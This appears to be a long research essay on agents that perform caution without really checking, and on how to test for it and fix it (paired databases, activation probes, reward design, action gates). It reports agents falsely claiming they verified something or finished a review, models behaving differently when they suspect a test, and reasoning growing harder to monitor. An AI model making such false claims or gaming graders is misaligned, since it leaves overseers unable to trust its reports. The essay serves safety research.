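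Research on causal confusion has applied the same idea to the experts that agents learn from. Researchers usually can't change what an expert sees midway through a task, but they can often choose how the task begins. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) present a method that varies the starting state and looks for parts of it that are statistically linked to both an observation and the expert's later actions. If the method finds none, it hides that observation from the learner, as one might cover the brake light on the dashboard. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides a real cause, and they demonstrate it on two simple control tasks. Testing for copied caution applies the idea to the trained agent instead of the expert.

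Changing the state catches run C as well as run B. The method's main weakness is that it covers only the hazards the tester thought of. For example, forty pairs that vary billing reports would not test whether an agent looks for directory junctions before it empties a folder.

### Forty pairs of databases

Suppose a tester runs an agent on 40 such pairs, with these invented results:

| | Nothing uses the table | The billing report uses it | Difference |
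|---|---|---|---|
| Announces a check | 39 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 0 |
| Deletes the table | 38 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 0.475 |

The state sensitivity is 0.95 − 0.475 = 0.475. A rough 95% interval, which treats the two columns as separate samples, is

$$0.475 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{40} + \frac{0.475 \times 0.525}{40}} \approx 0.475 \pm 0.17$$

or 0.31 to 0.64. Taking the pairing into account changes little here. The answer depends on how many pairs went the wrong way, with a deletion only on the unsafe copy. If none did, the interval is 0.32 to 0.63, and if two did, which is the most these totals allow, it is 0.29 to 0.66. Lin and colleagues got their paired intervals by resampling whole cases 10,000 times, which keeps the two halves of each pair together.

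The interval excludes 0, so the tester can conclude that the state influences what this agent does in cases like these. It also excludes 0.95, so this agent is much less careful than the one in run A. The announcement doesn't indicate which table is in danger, since at least 18 of the 19 harmful deletions came in runs where the agent had announced a check.

The harm this would do depends on how common unsafe tables are. If 2% of the tables in real requests are in use, the agent would delete a table in use about once in 105 requests. Seeing the agent delete a table should raise an observer's estimate of the chance that it was unused from 98% to 99%. For the agent of run A, the estimate would rise to 99.9%.

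Missed lookups can produce the same score as ignored results, so this result doesn't show that half of the agent's checks are empty. The tester can use the logs to separate the two. Suppose the query returned the billing report in 28 of the 40 unsafe runs, and the agent stopped in 21 of those. Then the agent ignored the report in 7 of the 19 wrong deletions and never received it in the other 12. The tester also can't treat the pairs as 40 independent cases if they are all small variations on one database.

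Even if an agent handles 100 unsafe cases without a wrong deletion, we can't rule out a failure rate of just under 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. An agent with a true failure rate of $p$ would get through all 100 with probability $(1-p)^{100}$, which is still about 5% when $p$ is 3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a wrong deletion.

All of those trials have to be unsafe ones. If 2% of the tables are in use, an agent that never checked anything would have a 13% chance of handling 100 ordinary requests without doing any damage.

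### Withholding the result

The tester can also leave the database unchanged and make the dependency query time out or return an error. A careful agent should try another way to get the information, ask someone or stop. An agent that has learned only to query and then delete will proceed, as agents did in about half of the episodes in which Lin and colleagues withheld a decisive record.

The tool's failure has to be obvious to the agent. If the broken tool returns an empty list, the agent has good reason to think that nothing uses the table, so deleting the table doesn't show carelessness.

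An agent may also have learned to stop at any error message, whatever the failed tool was for. To detect this, the tester can break a tool that has no bearing on safety, such as one that looks up when someone created the table. Combining these conditions separates agents that would look alike in a single test:

| Agent | Nothing uses the table | Report uses the table | Dependency query fails | Unrelated tool fails |
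|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the query's result | Deletes | Stops | Stops | Deletes |
| Announces a check but never queries | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Queries and ignores the result | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes | Deletes |
| Stops only at error messages | Deletes | Deletes | Stops | Stops |

The middle two agents behave identically, but a tester can distinguish them by reading the log. The agent in the bottom row would look careful to a tester who broke only the dependency query.

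### Editing the agent's own words

An agent that has written "I have verified this" may later treat the sentence as evidence, as Ortega and colleagues predicted. To check for this, a tester stops a session just before the deletion and makes three copies of the context. One copy contains the sentence, one lacks it, and one replaces it with a neutral sentence of the same length, in case any extra text changes the agent's behavior. The tester then lets the agent continue from each copy many times and counts the deletions.

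Sessions in which no query has run are the most informative. Suppose the agent deletes the table in 30% of continuations without the sentence and 80% with it. Then an unsupported claim has raised the deletion rate by 50 percentage points. If the context already contains a query with an empty result, the rates might be 97% and 98%, because the agent has real evidence with or without the sentence.

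Edits like this have changed models' actions before. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues changed the rate of covert actions by inserting or removing reasoning in which a model suspected it was being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reports that such reasoning can reduce covert actions and that removing it can increase them.

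If removing the sentence has no effect, the agent may be relying on the query's result, which is harmless, or it may have settled on deletion before it wrote the sentence. The method also needs access to the model's full reasoning, which outsiders often can't see. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, the researchers had only summaries of Claude Fable 5.2's reasoning, and the GPT models rarely returned any.

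### Reading the activations

A tester with access to the model's weights can examine whether the model represents a check as done, for example by training a probe on sessions where it is known whether the agent ran the check. The tester then applies the probe at the point where an agent falsely writes "verified". If the probe indicates "not done", the model contains information that contradicts what the agent wrote. If it indicates "done", the false sentence may have changed what the model represents, which is a different fault.

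Probes trained on a model's activations can be weak. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from deployment prompts in six models, and all six scored above 0.7 at the best layer. A score of 0.7 means that, given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranks them correctly 70% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. Scores at that level show that the models represent the difference, but they are too low for judging a single session. A probe for completed checks could also be detecting surface features, such as context length.

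A model may represent something without using it, so the tester also has to intervene in the model's processing. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Not to Imitate* with agents that look up written procedures from past tasks. Adding notes about when not to use a procedure made the agents less inclined to pick the wrong tool. Models draw on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. To test whether the notes were responsible, the researchers blocked attention to them at the point where the model chose a tool. In an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the odds of the wrong tool against the best alternative about thirtyfold. Blocking other text of the same length had no such effect. In a 14-billion-parameter model, blocking the notes raised the odds only about 1.3-fold.

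In the same way, a tester could block attention between the start of the deletion command and the list of dependencies. If the probability of deletion doesn't change, the model isn't using the list directly at that point, though it might still be using it indirectly, through a sentence it wrote earlier about the billing report.

This is the only one of the six methods that examines what the model relies on, as opposed to what its behavior depends on, and the two can differ. An agent might stop whenever a query returns more than a few lines, without using what the lines contain. It would still have a high state sensitivity on pairs in which every unsafe database produced a long list. Behavioral tests can rule out such shortcuts one at a time. To rule out this one, the tester would add a safe case that returns a long list of archived reports that no longer run, and an unsafe case that returns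 a single line naming a live report.

### Agents that recognize a test

A test is useful only if the agent behaves in it as it would at work. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous episodes. Suspicion may not have caused the difference, because the episodes that looked most like tests may also have had the most obvious dangers. Suspecting a test doesn't always make a model cautious, either. In one episode, a model reasoned that refusing might be correct, but guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done" and went ahead with it.

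Searching an agent's reasoning for suspicion that it is being tested won't find every case. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work suggesting that what models learn about tests during training may make them behave more safely even when they never mention a test.

A tester's change to the state can reveal the test. A billing report created ten minutes ago, with no owner and no past runs, looks planted. If the agent stops for that reason, its measured state sensitivity will be too high. To reduce this risk, the tester can copy dependencies from real systems and make an equally recent but harmless edit to the safe database. People who don't know which copy is unsafe can then try to identify it from the dates and history alone. If they do better than chance, the pair isn't realistic enough.

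### Reasoning that leaves less on the page

Tests that rely on what the model writes are likely to become less informative. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models before release, warned that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The technical report behind the warning, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), reports that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

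One measure is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested before it was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue. Their paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without written steps as they get better at predicting text, though it calls this an imperfect proxy for how hard a model is to monitor.

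Counting markers and editing sentences will reveal less as more of the decision happens outside the text. Changing the state and withholding results should remain more effective, because the agent still has to call a tool to learn which reports use a table, and the call appears in the log.

### An experiment that could blame the demonstrations

None of the six methods shows where a fault came from. An agent with a state sensitivity of 0.475 might have copied its checks from demonstrations, learned them from a careless grader, or both. To find out whether demonstrations caused the fault, researchers could run a fuller version of the fine-tuning test suggested earlier, varying only the demonstrations.

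They could start with one pretrained model that has had no reinforcement learning, and fine-tune copies of it on 1,000 sessions each, recorded by people. Every session would contain an announced check and a real query. The copies would differ in what followed:

| Copy | Results of the queries | What the demonstrator does |
|---|---|---|
| Clear runs only | 1,000 empty | Deletes every time |
| Problems included | 800 empty, 200 with a dependency | Deletes after an empty result, stops after a dependency |
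| Problems shuffled | 800 empty, 200 with a dependency | Stops in 200 sessions chosen at random |

The shuffled copy is a control, since training on sessions that end in stopping might make a model more hesitant in general. It is trained on as many stops as the copy with problems included, but the stops in its training sessions are unrelated to the results. The researchers would also test the original model, giving it a few examples of the tool format so that it can do the task.

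If the demonstrations cause the copied caution, the copy trained on clear runs and the shuffled copy should both have much lower state sensitivity than the copy trained on problems. The strongest evidence against the demonstrations would be high state sensitivity in the original model and low state sensitivity in the copy trained on clear runs, because fine-tuning would then have removed care that the original model had. If the original model and the first two copies all scored high, the researchers would have to look for the cause in later training.

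The test databases should include kinds of dependency that never appeared in training, such as a scheduled job instead of a report. Otherwise a copy could succeed by memorizing what a bad result looks like. With 40 pairs per copy, the researchers could detect a gap of a little over 0.2 between two copies, and detecting a gap half that size would take about four times as many pairs. They would need to repeat each fine-tuning run several times, since two copies trained on the same data can turn out differently.

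*When Not to Imitate* gives some reason to expect an effect. Adding procedures drawn only from successful tasks strengthened the agents' preference for a wrong tool that resembled the right one. The preference rose from 7.31 to 10.71 when the agent retrieved two such procedures, and fell to 2.26 when they came with notes on their limits. But the procedures were in the prompt, so this is evidence about copying from context, not about fine-tuning.

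Luo and colleagues did change the training data. They had a student model produce a solution and a stronger model check and repair it, then trained the student only on the stronger model's part. On command-line tasks, their students' success rates were 4.5 to 8.6 percentage points higher than those of students trained on the stronger model's complete sessions. They kept only successful sessions. Unlike in the example of the thousand deletions, this filter didn't remove every case where the check mattered, because the stronger model could find an error, fix it and still finish the task.

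## Whether better training or outside checks can fix it

The three views suggest different fixes. Someone who blames copying will want to change the demonstrations, while someone who blames reward will want to change the grader. On the hopeful view, an agent that already shows the signs of checking mostly needs practice on tasks it will fail if it checks poorly. Developers can also have the harness enforce the check without retraining the model, which could help whatever the cause.

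The remedies for copying have the longest record, because robotics researchers needed them first.

### Testing which inputs matter

To cure causal confusion, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any combination of its inputs, then find out which combination works. The method has four steps:

1. Describe each situation by $n$ separate quantities, such as the pedestrian's position and the state of the brake light. Each either influences the expert or doesn't, so there are $2^n$ possible explanations of the expert's behavior. A list $G$ of ones and zeros stands for one of them, with a 1 for each supposed cause.
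2. Train the network on the demonstrations, drawing $G$ at random each time. Blank out the inputs marked 0 and show the network both the remaining inputs and $G$ itself.
3. Choose a $G$, let the network act on it for a whole episode, and record the total reward.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the reward from $G$, which gives each input $i$ a weight $w_i$. Draw the next $G$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\sum_i w_i G_i)$, return to step 3, and finally keep the most probable $G$.

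Suppose a driving network has two inputs and gets a reward of 10 when it uses only the pedestrian, 1 when it uses only the light, 4 with both and 0 with neither. The fitted weights are 6.5 for the pedestrian and −2.5 for the light, so the method keeps the pedestrian and hides the light. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion combinations. The linear model avoids having to try them all, but it assumes that each input adds to the reward separately.

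A variant queries the expert about the situations in which the candidate policies disagree most, instead of running whole episodes, and favors the $G$ that best matches the answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions identified the true causes. With trial runs, the network performed nearly as well after tens of episodes as one that had never seen the misleading input. Trial runs also worked on the Atari games, and in Pong and UpNDown the network fully matched the one that had never seen the misleading input. Asking the expert did not work on the Atari games, perhaps because agreement with an expert is an imperfect stand-in for reward.

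The method depends on each input representing a separate quantity. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the MountainCar inputs so that each number mixed several quantities, the reward fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert answers. The algorithm doesn't carry over directly to language agents, because their context is thousands of tokens of text rather than a list of separate quantities. The principle still applies, since an intervention can distinguish between explanations that fit the recordings equally well.

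### Correcting the learner or hiding the cue

In DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published in 2011, the learner drives and the expert marks what they would have done in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the training set, retrain, and repeat. A network that brakes only when the light is on will soon approach a pedestrian with the light off. The expert marks "brake" there, so the light no longer reliably predicts braking in the new data.

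Wen and colleagues designed a remedy that needs only the recordings. The first half of the policy compresses recent observations into a set of features, and a rival network learns to predict the previous action from them. Training pushes the policy to predict the expert's next action while making the rival's predictions inaccurate. The rival also receives the next action, so the policy has to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. Removing all of it would discard information that helps predict the next action, because the two actions are often similar.

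They compared the remedies on six simulated robots. These are the average rewards on three of them:

| Method | Needed beyond the recordings | Hopper | Walker2D | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | Nothing | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Randomly blanking older observations | Nothing | 223 | 283 | 406 |
| Rival network | Nothing | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| De Haan and colleagues' method | 100 interactions with the environment | 145 | 474 | 714 |
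| DAgger, 100 queries | Expert and environment | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert and environment | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| The expert | | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The rival network did well for a method with no access to an expert, but developers have to know the misleading cue in advance. Wen and colleagues also say it did not yet bring a significant improvement when the learner worked from images. They think de Haan and colleagues' method did badly in these tests because it could not separate the inputs. That method had beaten DAgger with far fewer queries on the original, simpler versions of MountainCar and Hopper.

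Pfrommer and colleagues find the cue by varying the starting state. They vary the start because nearly all later events share some earlier cause, which makes everything look related. In their two simulated tasks, hiding the observations that the method picked out worked much better than ordinary cloning, though in one task it worked less well than hiding the cue by hand. The method needs no expert queries or rewards, but someone has to record the expert from starting states that the researchers choose.

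The obvious cue to hide from a language agent is its own claim to have verified something. A harness could remove such claims from the context and keep the tool results. MiroThinker's harness does the reverse. Removing the claims might make an agent more careful, but that is a guess.

### Changing the demonstrations of careful work

Varying the starting state is easier in software than on the road, because a developer can copy a database and add one report. Suppose the developer replaces the thousand deletions with 500 pairs of sessions. Both sessions in a pair have the same request and the same database, except that in one of them a report reads the table. The demonstrator stops in that session and deletes the table in the other.

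A model that ignores the query can now do no better than give each decision a 50% probability. Its loss on the decision is then 0.69 nats per run, or 693 nats over the dataset, about seven times the 98 nats in the original set. Pairing also removes other clues. A name like "old_orders" appears once before a deletion and once before a stop, so it predicts neither.

The evidence that this would work on agents is indirect. Luo and colleagues got better results by training student models on a stronger model's repairs than on its complete sessions, but they did not vary what the checks found. The three-way fine-tuning experiment described earlier would test this properly.

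Developers who can't build pairs can at least keep the runs in which the agent rightly stops. In the thousand deletions, only the 20 stopped runs could teach the agent to read the query's result. The filter should also require that the agent ran the query before stopping, because training on runs where it gives up without looking would teach it to refuse.

Removing claims that have no matching tool call takes more thought. The engineer who deletes 90 tables from memory writes "checked, nothing uses this" each time. A developer could set $m_t = 0$ for that sentence so that the model doesn't learn to write it, but the sentence would still be in the context, and the model would still learn to delete a table after an unsupported claim. Cutting the sentence avoids this, but the model would still train on 90 sessions in which someone deletes a table without checking. It would make fewer false claims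 but be no more careful. If the developer still has a copy of the database, it would be better to run a query that checks whether anything uses the table, and insert the query and its real result before the deletion.

Adding mistakes for the demonstrator to catch can backfire if the model learns to make the mistakes too. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FaithEyes*, trained models that answer questions about pictures by writing code to crop and enlarge them. In some of their examples, the first crop misses the object in question and the second finds it. They left the first attempt in the context but trained only on the response after it, so that the model wouldn't learn a "deliberately-wrong-then-correct" pattern. The same precaution would suit demonstrations in which an agent writes a deliberate bug and then finds it. *FaithEyes* doesn't compare training with and without this precaution,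 so its effect is unknown.

### A teacher that steps in before the call runs

DAgger corrects the learner's mistakes after it makes them, which is a problem when the mistake is deleting a database table. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct mistakes before any tool call runs. A small student model writes a few tokens at a time, and a larger teacher model accepts each token that is among those it rates most likely. The teacher replaces the first token it rejects with its own most likely token, and the student continues from there. A tool call runs only after the teacher has approved the whole turn. The student is then trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the approved text.

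They compared this with ordinary distillation on the student's own runs, where the student's tool calls run before the teacher scores them. Both students then had the same amount of reinforcement learning. Averaged over benchmarks, the share of questions with at least one right answer in four attempts rose from 32.1% to 34.6% for questions that needed a search tool, and from 67.2% to 70.0% for questions about images.

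The corrections inside tool calls seem to have mattered most, though they made up only 0.82% of the tokens in the image tasks. When Park and colleagues switched off only those corrections, the score on the hardest image benchmark, measured before reinforcement learning, fell from 65.0% to 50.5%, below the 58.0% that ordinary distillation had reached. They trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

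The tests didn't cover code execution or databases, where performative caution does the most harm. The method may also fail to remove false claims, because the teacher accepts any token that it might plausibly have written, and "verified" is a plausible word after "I have". If the teacher also copies the signs of careful work without doing the checks, the model it trains will learn to do the same.

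DAgger-style correction can teach the student that its own claims are not evidence, because the training data can include cases where the student writes an unsupported "verified" and the teacher then runs the query. According to Ortega and colleagues, a model trained only on other people's sessions misses this lesson. A teacher that prevents every bad step gives the student fewer chances to learn it.

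### Rewarding checks that help

*FaithEyes* also provides something that OpenAI's diagnosis of o3 lacked, an experiment that changes the reward and retrains the model. Its tool reward is

$$r_{\text{tool}} = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{failed}} + n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{calls}}}$$

A second copy of the model judges whether each crop shows what the question asks about. It gets the question and the crop, but not the reasoning behind the crop. The agent receives the verdict, so it can try again.

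To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues took the runs that ended in a correct answer and counted how many contained a helpful crop:

| Training | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Verdicts shown, reward not scaled by helpfulness | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Reward scaled, verdicts not shown | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Neither | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

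With neither change, over 95% of the model's correct answers on the benchmark with the largest images came with no useful crop, because the model was looking at the wrong part of the picture. This is good evidence that rewards can determine whether a tool call is useful or only for show, at least in 7-billion-parameter vision models. Accuracy changed much less, from 76.1% to 79.4% on the three benchmarks, so scoring only the answers would have shown little of the improvement.

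When the team raised the weight of $r_{\text{tool}}$ too far, accuracy fell, apparently because the model was choosing calls that would score well with the judge. When they rewarded only correct answers, the model nearly stopped using tools. The tool reward is also given for finding relevant evidence whether or not the model uses it, so the agent in run C, which finds the billing report and deletes the table anyway, would get full marks for its query.

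For an agent that changes things, the grader should therefore score the final state as well as the log. A grader that scores only the state will miss most careless work, because skipping a check usually does no harm. In the earlier invented example, checking received an average reward of 0.95, while falsely claiming to have checked received 0.98 because only 2% of the tables were in use. If half the tables in training are in use, a grader that detects only broken reports will catch half the false claims, and their average reward will fall to 0.50. Varying the state therefore helps when training with rewards as well as with demonstrations, provided the agent can't tell from the request which tables are in use.

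Reading the log would catch more false claims, but when doing a check reduces the agent's reward by 0.5, admitting to skipping it still earns more (0.60) than doing it (0.50). The developer could lower the reward for admissions to 0.40. But if the grader catches only 45% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.55 on average, and the agent does best by lying. So the grader has to become good at catching false claims before the developer lowers the reward for admissions.

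### Rewarding the admission of failure

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI responded to o3's invented actions by training later models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The idea is sound because any report of success on an impossible task must be false, so the grader can reject it without checking a log.

The GPT-5.6 models came after this change and still falsely claimed a complete review in nearly half of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the rates would have been worse without the training, because outsiders don't have a copy of the model that skipped it.

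A difference between the tasks may also explain the result. On an impossible task, something blocks the agent, such as a missing file or a broken tool. In OverclaimBench, the agent stopped reading even though nothing blocked it. A model could learn to report obstacles without learning to report that it skipped work it could have done. Training on long but possible tasks, with a program that compares the agent's report with the files it opened, would address this gap more directly.

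### Teaching the reasons for caution

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and said it was exploring training methods meant to teach models why its principles matter. OpenAI argues that more capable models need judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

In the deletion example, such training would explain that the query is meant to find anything the deletion would break. An agent that learned this might also look for scheduled jobs, even though every demonstration involved a report. The earlier loss calculation gives this some support, since the training signal for reading the query's result was stronger when demonstrators wrote down why they stopped.

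But a model can copy reasons without acting on them, just as Liu and colleagues' model restated the task without acting on the restatement. Tang, Li and Li's results also suggest that ignorance of the danger is seldom why models act dangerously. Explanations seem most likely to help when they include what the check found and that finding varies between examples. OpenAI has described this as work in progress, so it should not yet count as a tested remedy.

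### Checks that the harness enforces

All of these remedies try to make the model more likely to check. A harness can instead block every consequential action until a check has been done. In run B, it would pause the deletion, run the dependency query itself and cancel the deletion if it found any dependencies. This would protect the table even if the agent wrote "let me check" and then didn't.

The checks that need the least compute don't use a model. The verifier in *Look Before You Leap* takes about 2.6 milliseconds to check a shell command for bad syntax, missing programs and options that don't exist. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The checks for syntax and missing programs caught half of the errors with no false alarms. A developer could let those two checks block commands and have the options check only give warnings.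 However, the invalid commands were artificial, and the verifier can't detect whether a valid command does harm.

Judging that requires looking for problems in the particular case. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), by Oh, Heo and colleagues, presents BlackSwan, a procedure that interrupts an agent before every action that changes something. The model first writes down what the action should achieve, then lists specific ways the action could be wrong. Only then may it run read-only queries, and it must label each suspicion as confirmed, dismissed or impossible to settle in advance. One confirmed suspicion blocks the action.

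One example is an agent that has to split a dinner bill among the people who attended. It can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who sent a message to cancel. The agent would miss that message if it looked only for evidence supporting the charges, but it might find it by checking for reasons they could be wrong.

On the 417 harder tasks of AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the same model completed 58.4% without verification and 84.7% with BlackSwan. Oh and colleagues also separated two parts of the design, with the model's extended reasoning switched off:

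| Question the model asks | Suspicions or conditions fixed before testing | Formed during testing |
|---|---|---|
| How could this action be wrong? | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| What must be true for it to be right? | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Asking the harder question brought almost no improvement unless the model had to commit to its suspicions first. This is probably the best support in this section for the hopeful view, because following a prescribed form did lead to substantive work. But that form required a verdict on every suspicion, so the model couldn't drop an awkward one, whereas an agent that only writes "let me check" hasn't committed to anything.

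On three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks, but at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. The fourth model was already completing 77.5% of tasks and improved by only 6 points. The most common remaining error was that the agent never attempted a required change, which is hard for BlackSwan to catch because it runs only when the agent proposes a change. The model also still decides whether a suspicion holds, so it could give a verdict without doing a real check.

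### A gate that never sees the agent's account

A separate judge can check the work without relying on the agent's word. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for desktop tasks with a "finish gate". When the agent declares it has finished, a fresh model call receives the original instruction and read-only access to the machine. It never sees the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. If it finds a fault, it sends the agent back, up to three times. It catches failures such as a calendar import that left only 8 of the 14 events in the calendar's own storage.

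Over 108 long tasks, removing the gate lowered the average score for partly completed work from 61.6% to 57.5%, and the share of full successes from 26.9% to 23.1%. The gate's benefit came from the faults it sent back for repair. Eight of its nine final rejections were right, but it also passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. Of the 105 results it judged, 28% were fully correct, compared with 29% of the 96 it passed, so a final pass was almost no evidence that a result was fully correct.

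Yang and colleagues attribute most of the misses to reasoning errors. The gate can detect a missing or misplaced file, but if the agent misread the source and computed the wrong total, a second model reading the same source may well make the same mistake. Withholding the agent's account from the judge removes one source of false agreement but doesn't prevent these shared mistakes.

A finish gate also runs too late to prevent irreversible actions. It could detect that the table had been deleted, but it couldn't restore it. Deletions need a gate before the action, and a finish gate is better suited to catching false reports and unfinished work.

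### What a gate leaves out

A gate checks only what someone thought to specify. A rule that looks for reports that read a table would not have caught the directory junctions behind the 48,218 deleted files. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system meant to make the specification easier to write. The user lists what must change and what must stay as it is. Someone who postpones a briefing, for example, can mark a flight booking as untouchable, and a separate verifier then inspects the screen to check that the briefing has moved and the booking has not changed. In a benchmark of 36 tasks, this improved compliance but required more computation. TaskVM still protects only what the user lists or the system can see, and a user who needs the agent to find the billing report would not know to list it.

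The other objection is that an agent may start to rely on the gate instead of checking carefully itself. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 tables that users ask an agent to delete are in use, and that a careful agent with no gate catches 90% of them, while a gate alone catches 80%.

| Arrangement | Tables in use deleted, per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| Careful agent, no gate | 2 |
| Careful agent and gate, if their misses are independent | 0.4 |
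| Agent that has stopped checking, with gate | 4 |

The gate is a large improvement as long as the agent stays careful, but it is worse than no gate if the agent stops checking because the gate is there.

Yang and colleagues and Oh and colleagues added their checks to finished models, so we can't tell from their results whether an agent trained behind a gate would stop checking for itself. If the gate quietly blocks bad deletions during training, the agent can save effort by skipping the check without losing any reward. Giving blocked deletions a reward of 0 penalizes skipping, but the penalty can be too small. If 2% of the tables are in use and the gate catches 80% of attempts to delete them, skipping the check lowers the reward by an average of 0.016 per run, while checking lowers it by 0.05. Checking would increase the average reward only if more than about 6% of the tables in training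 were in use.
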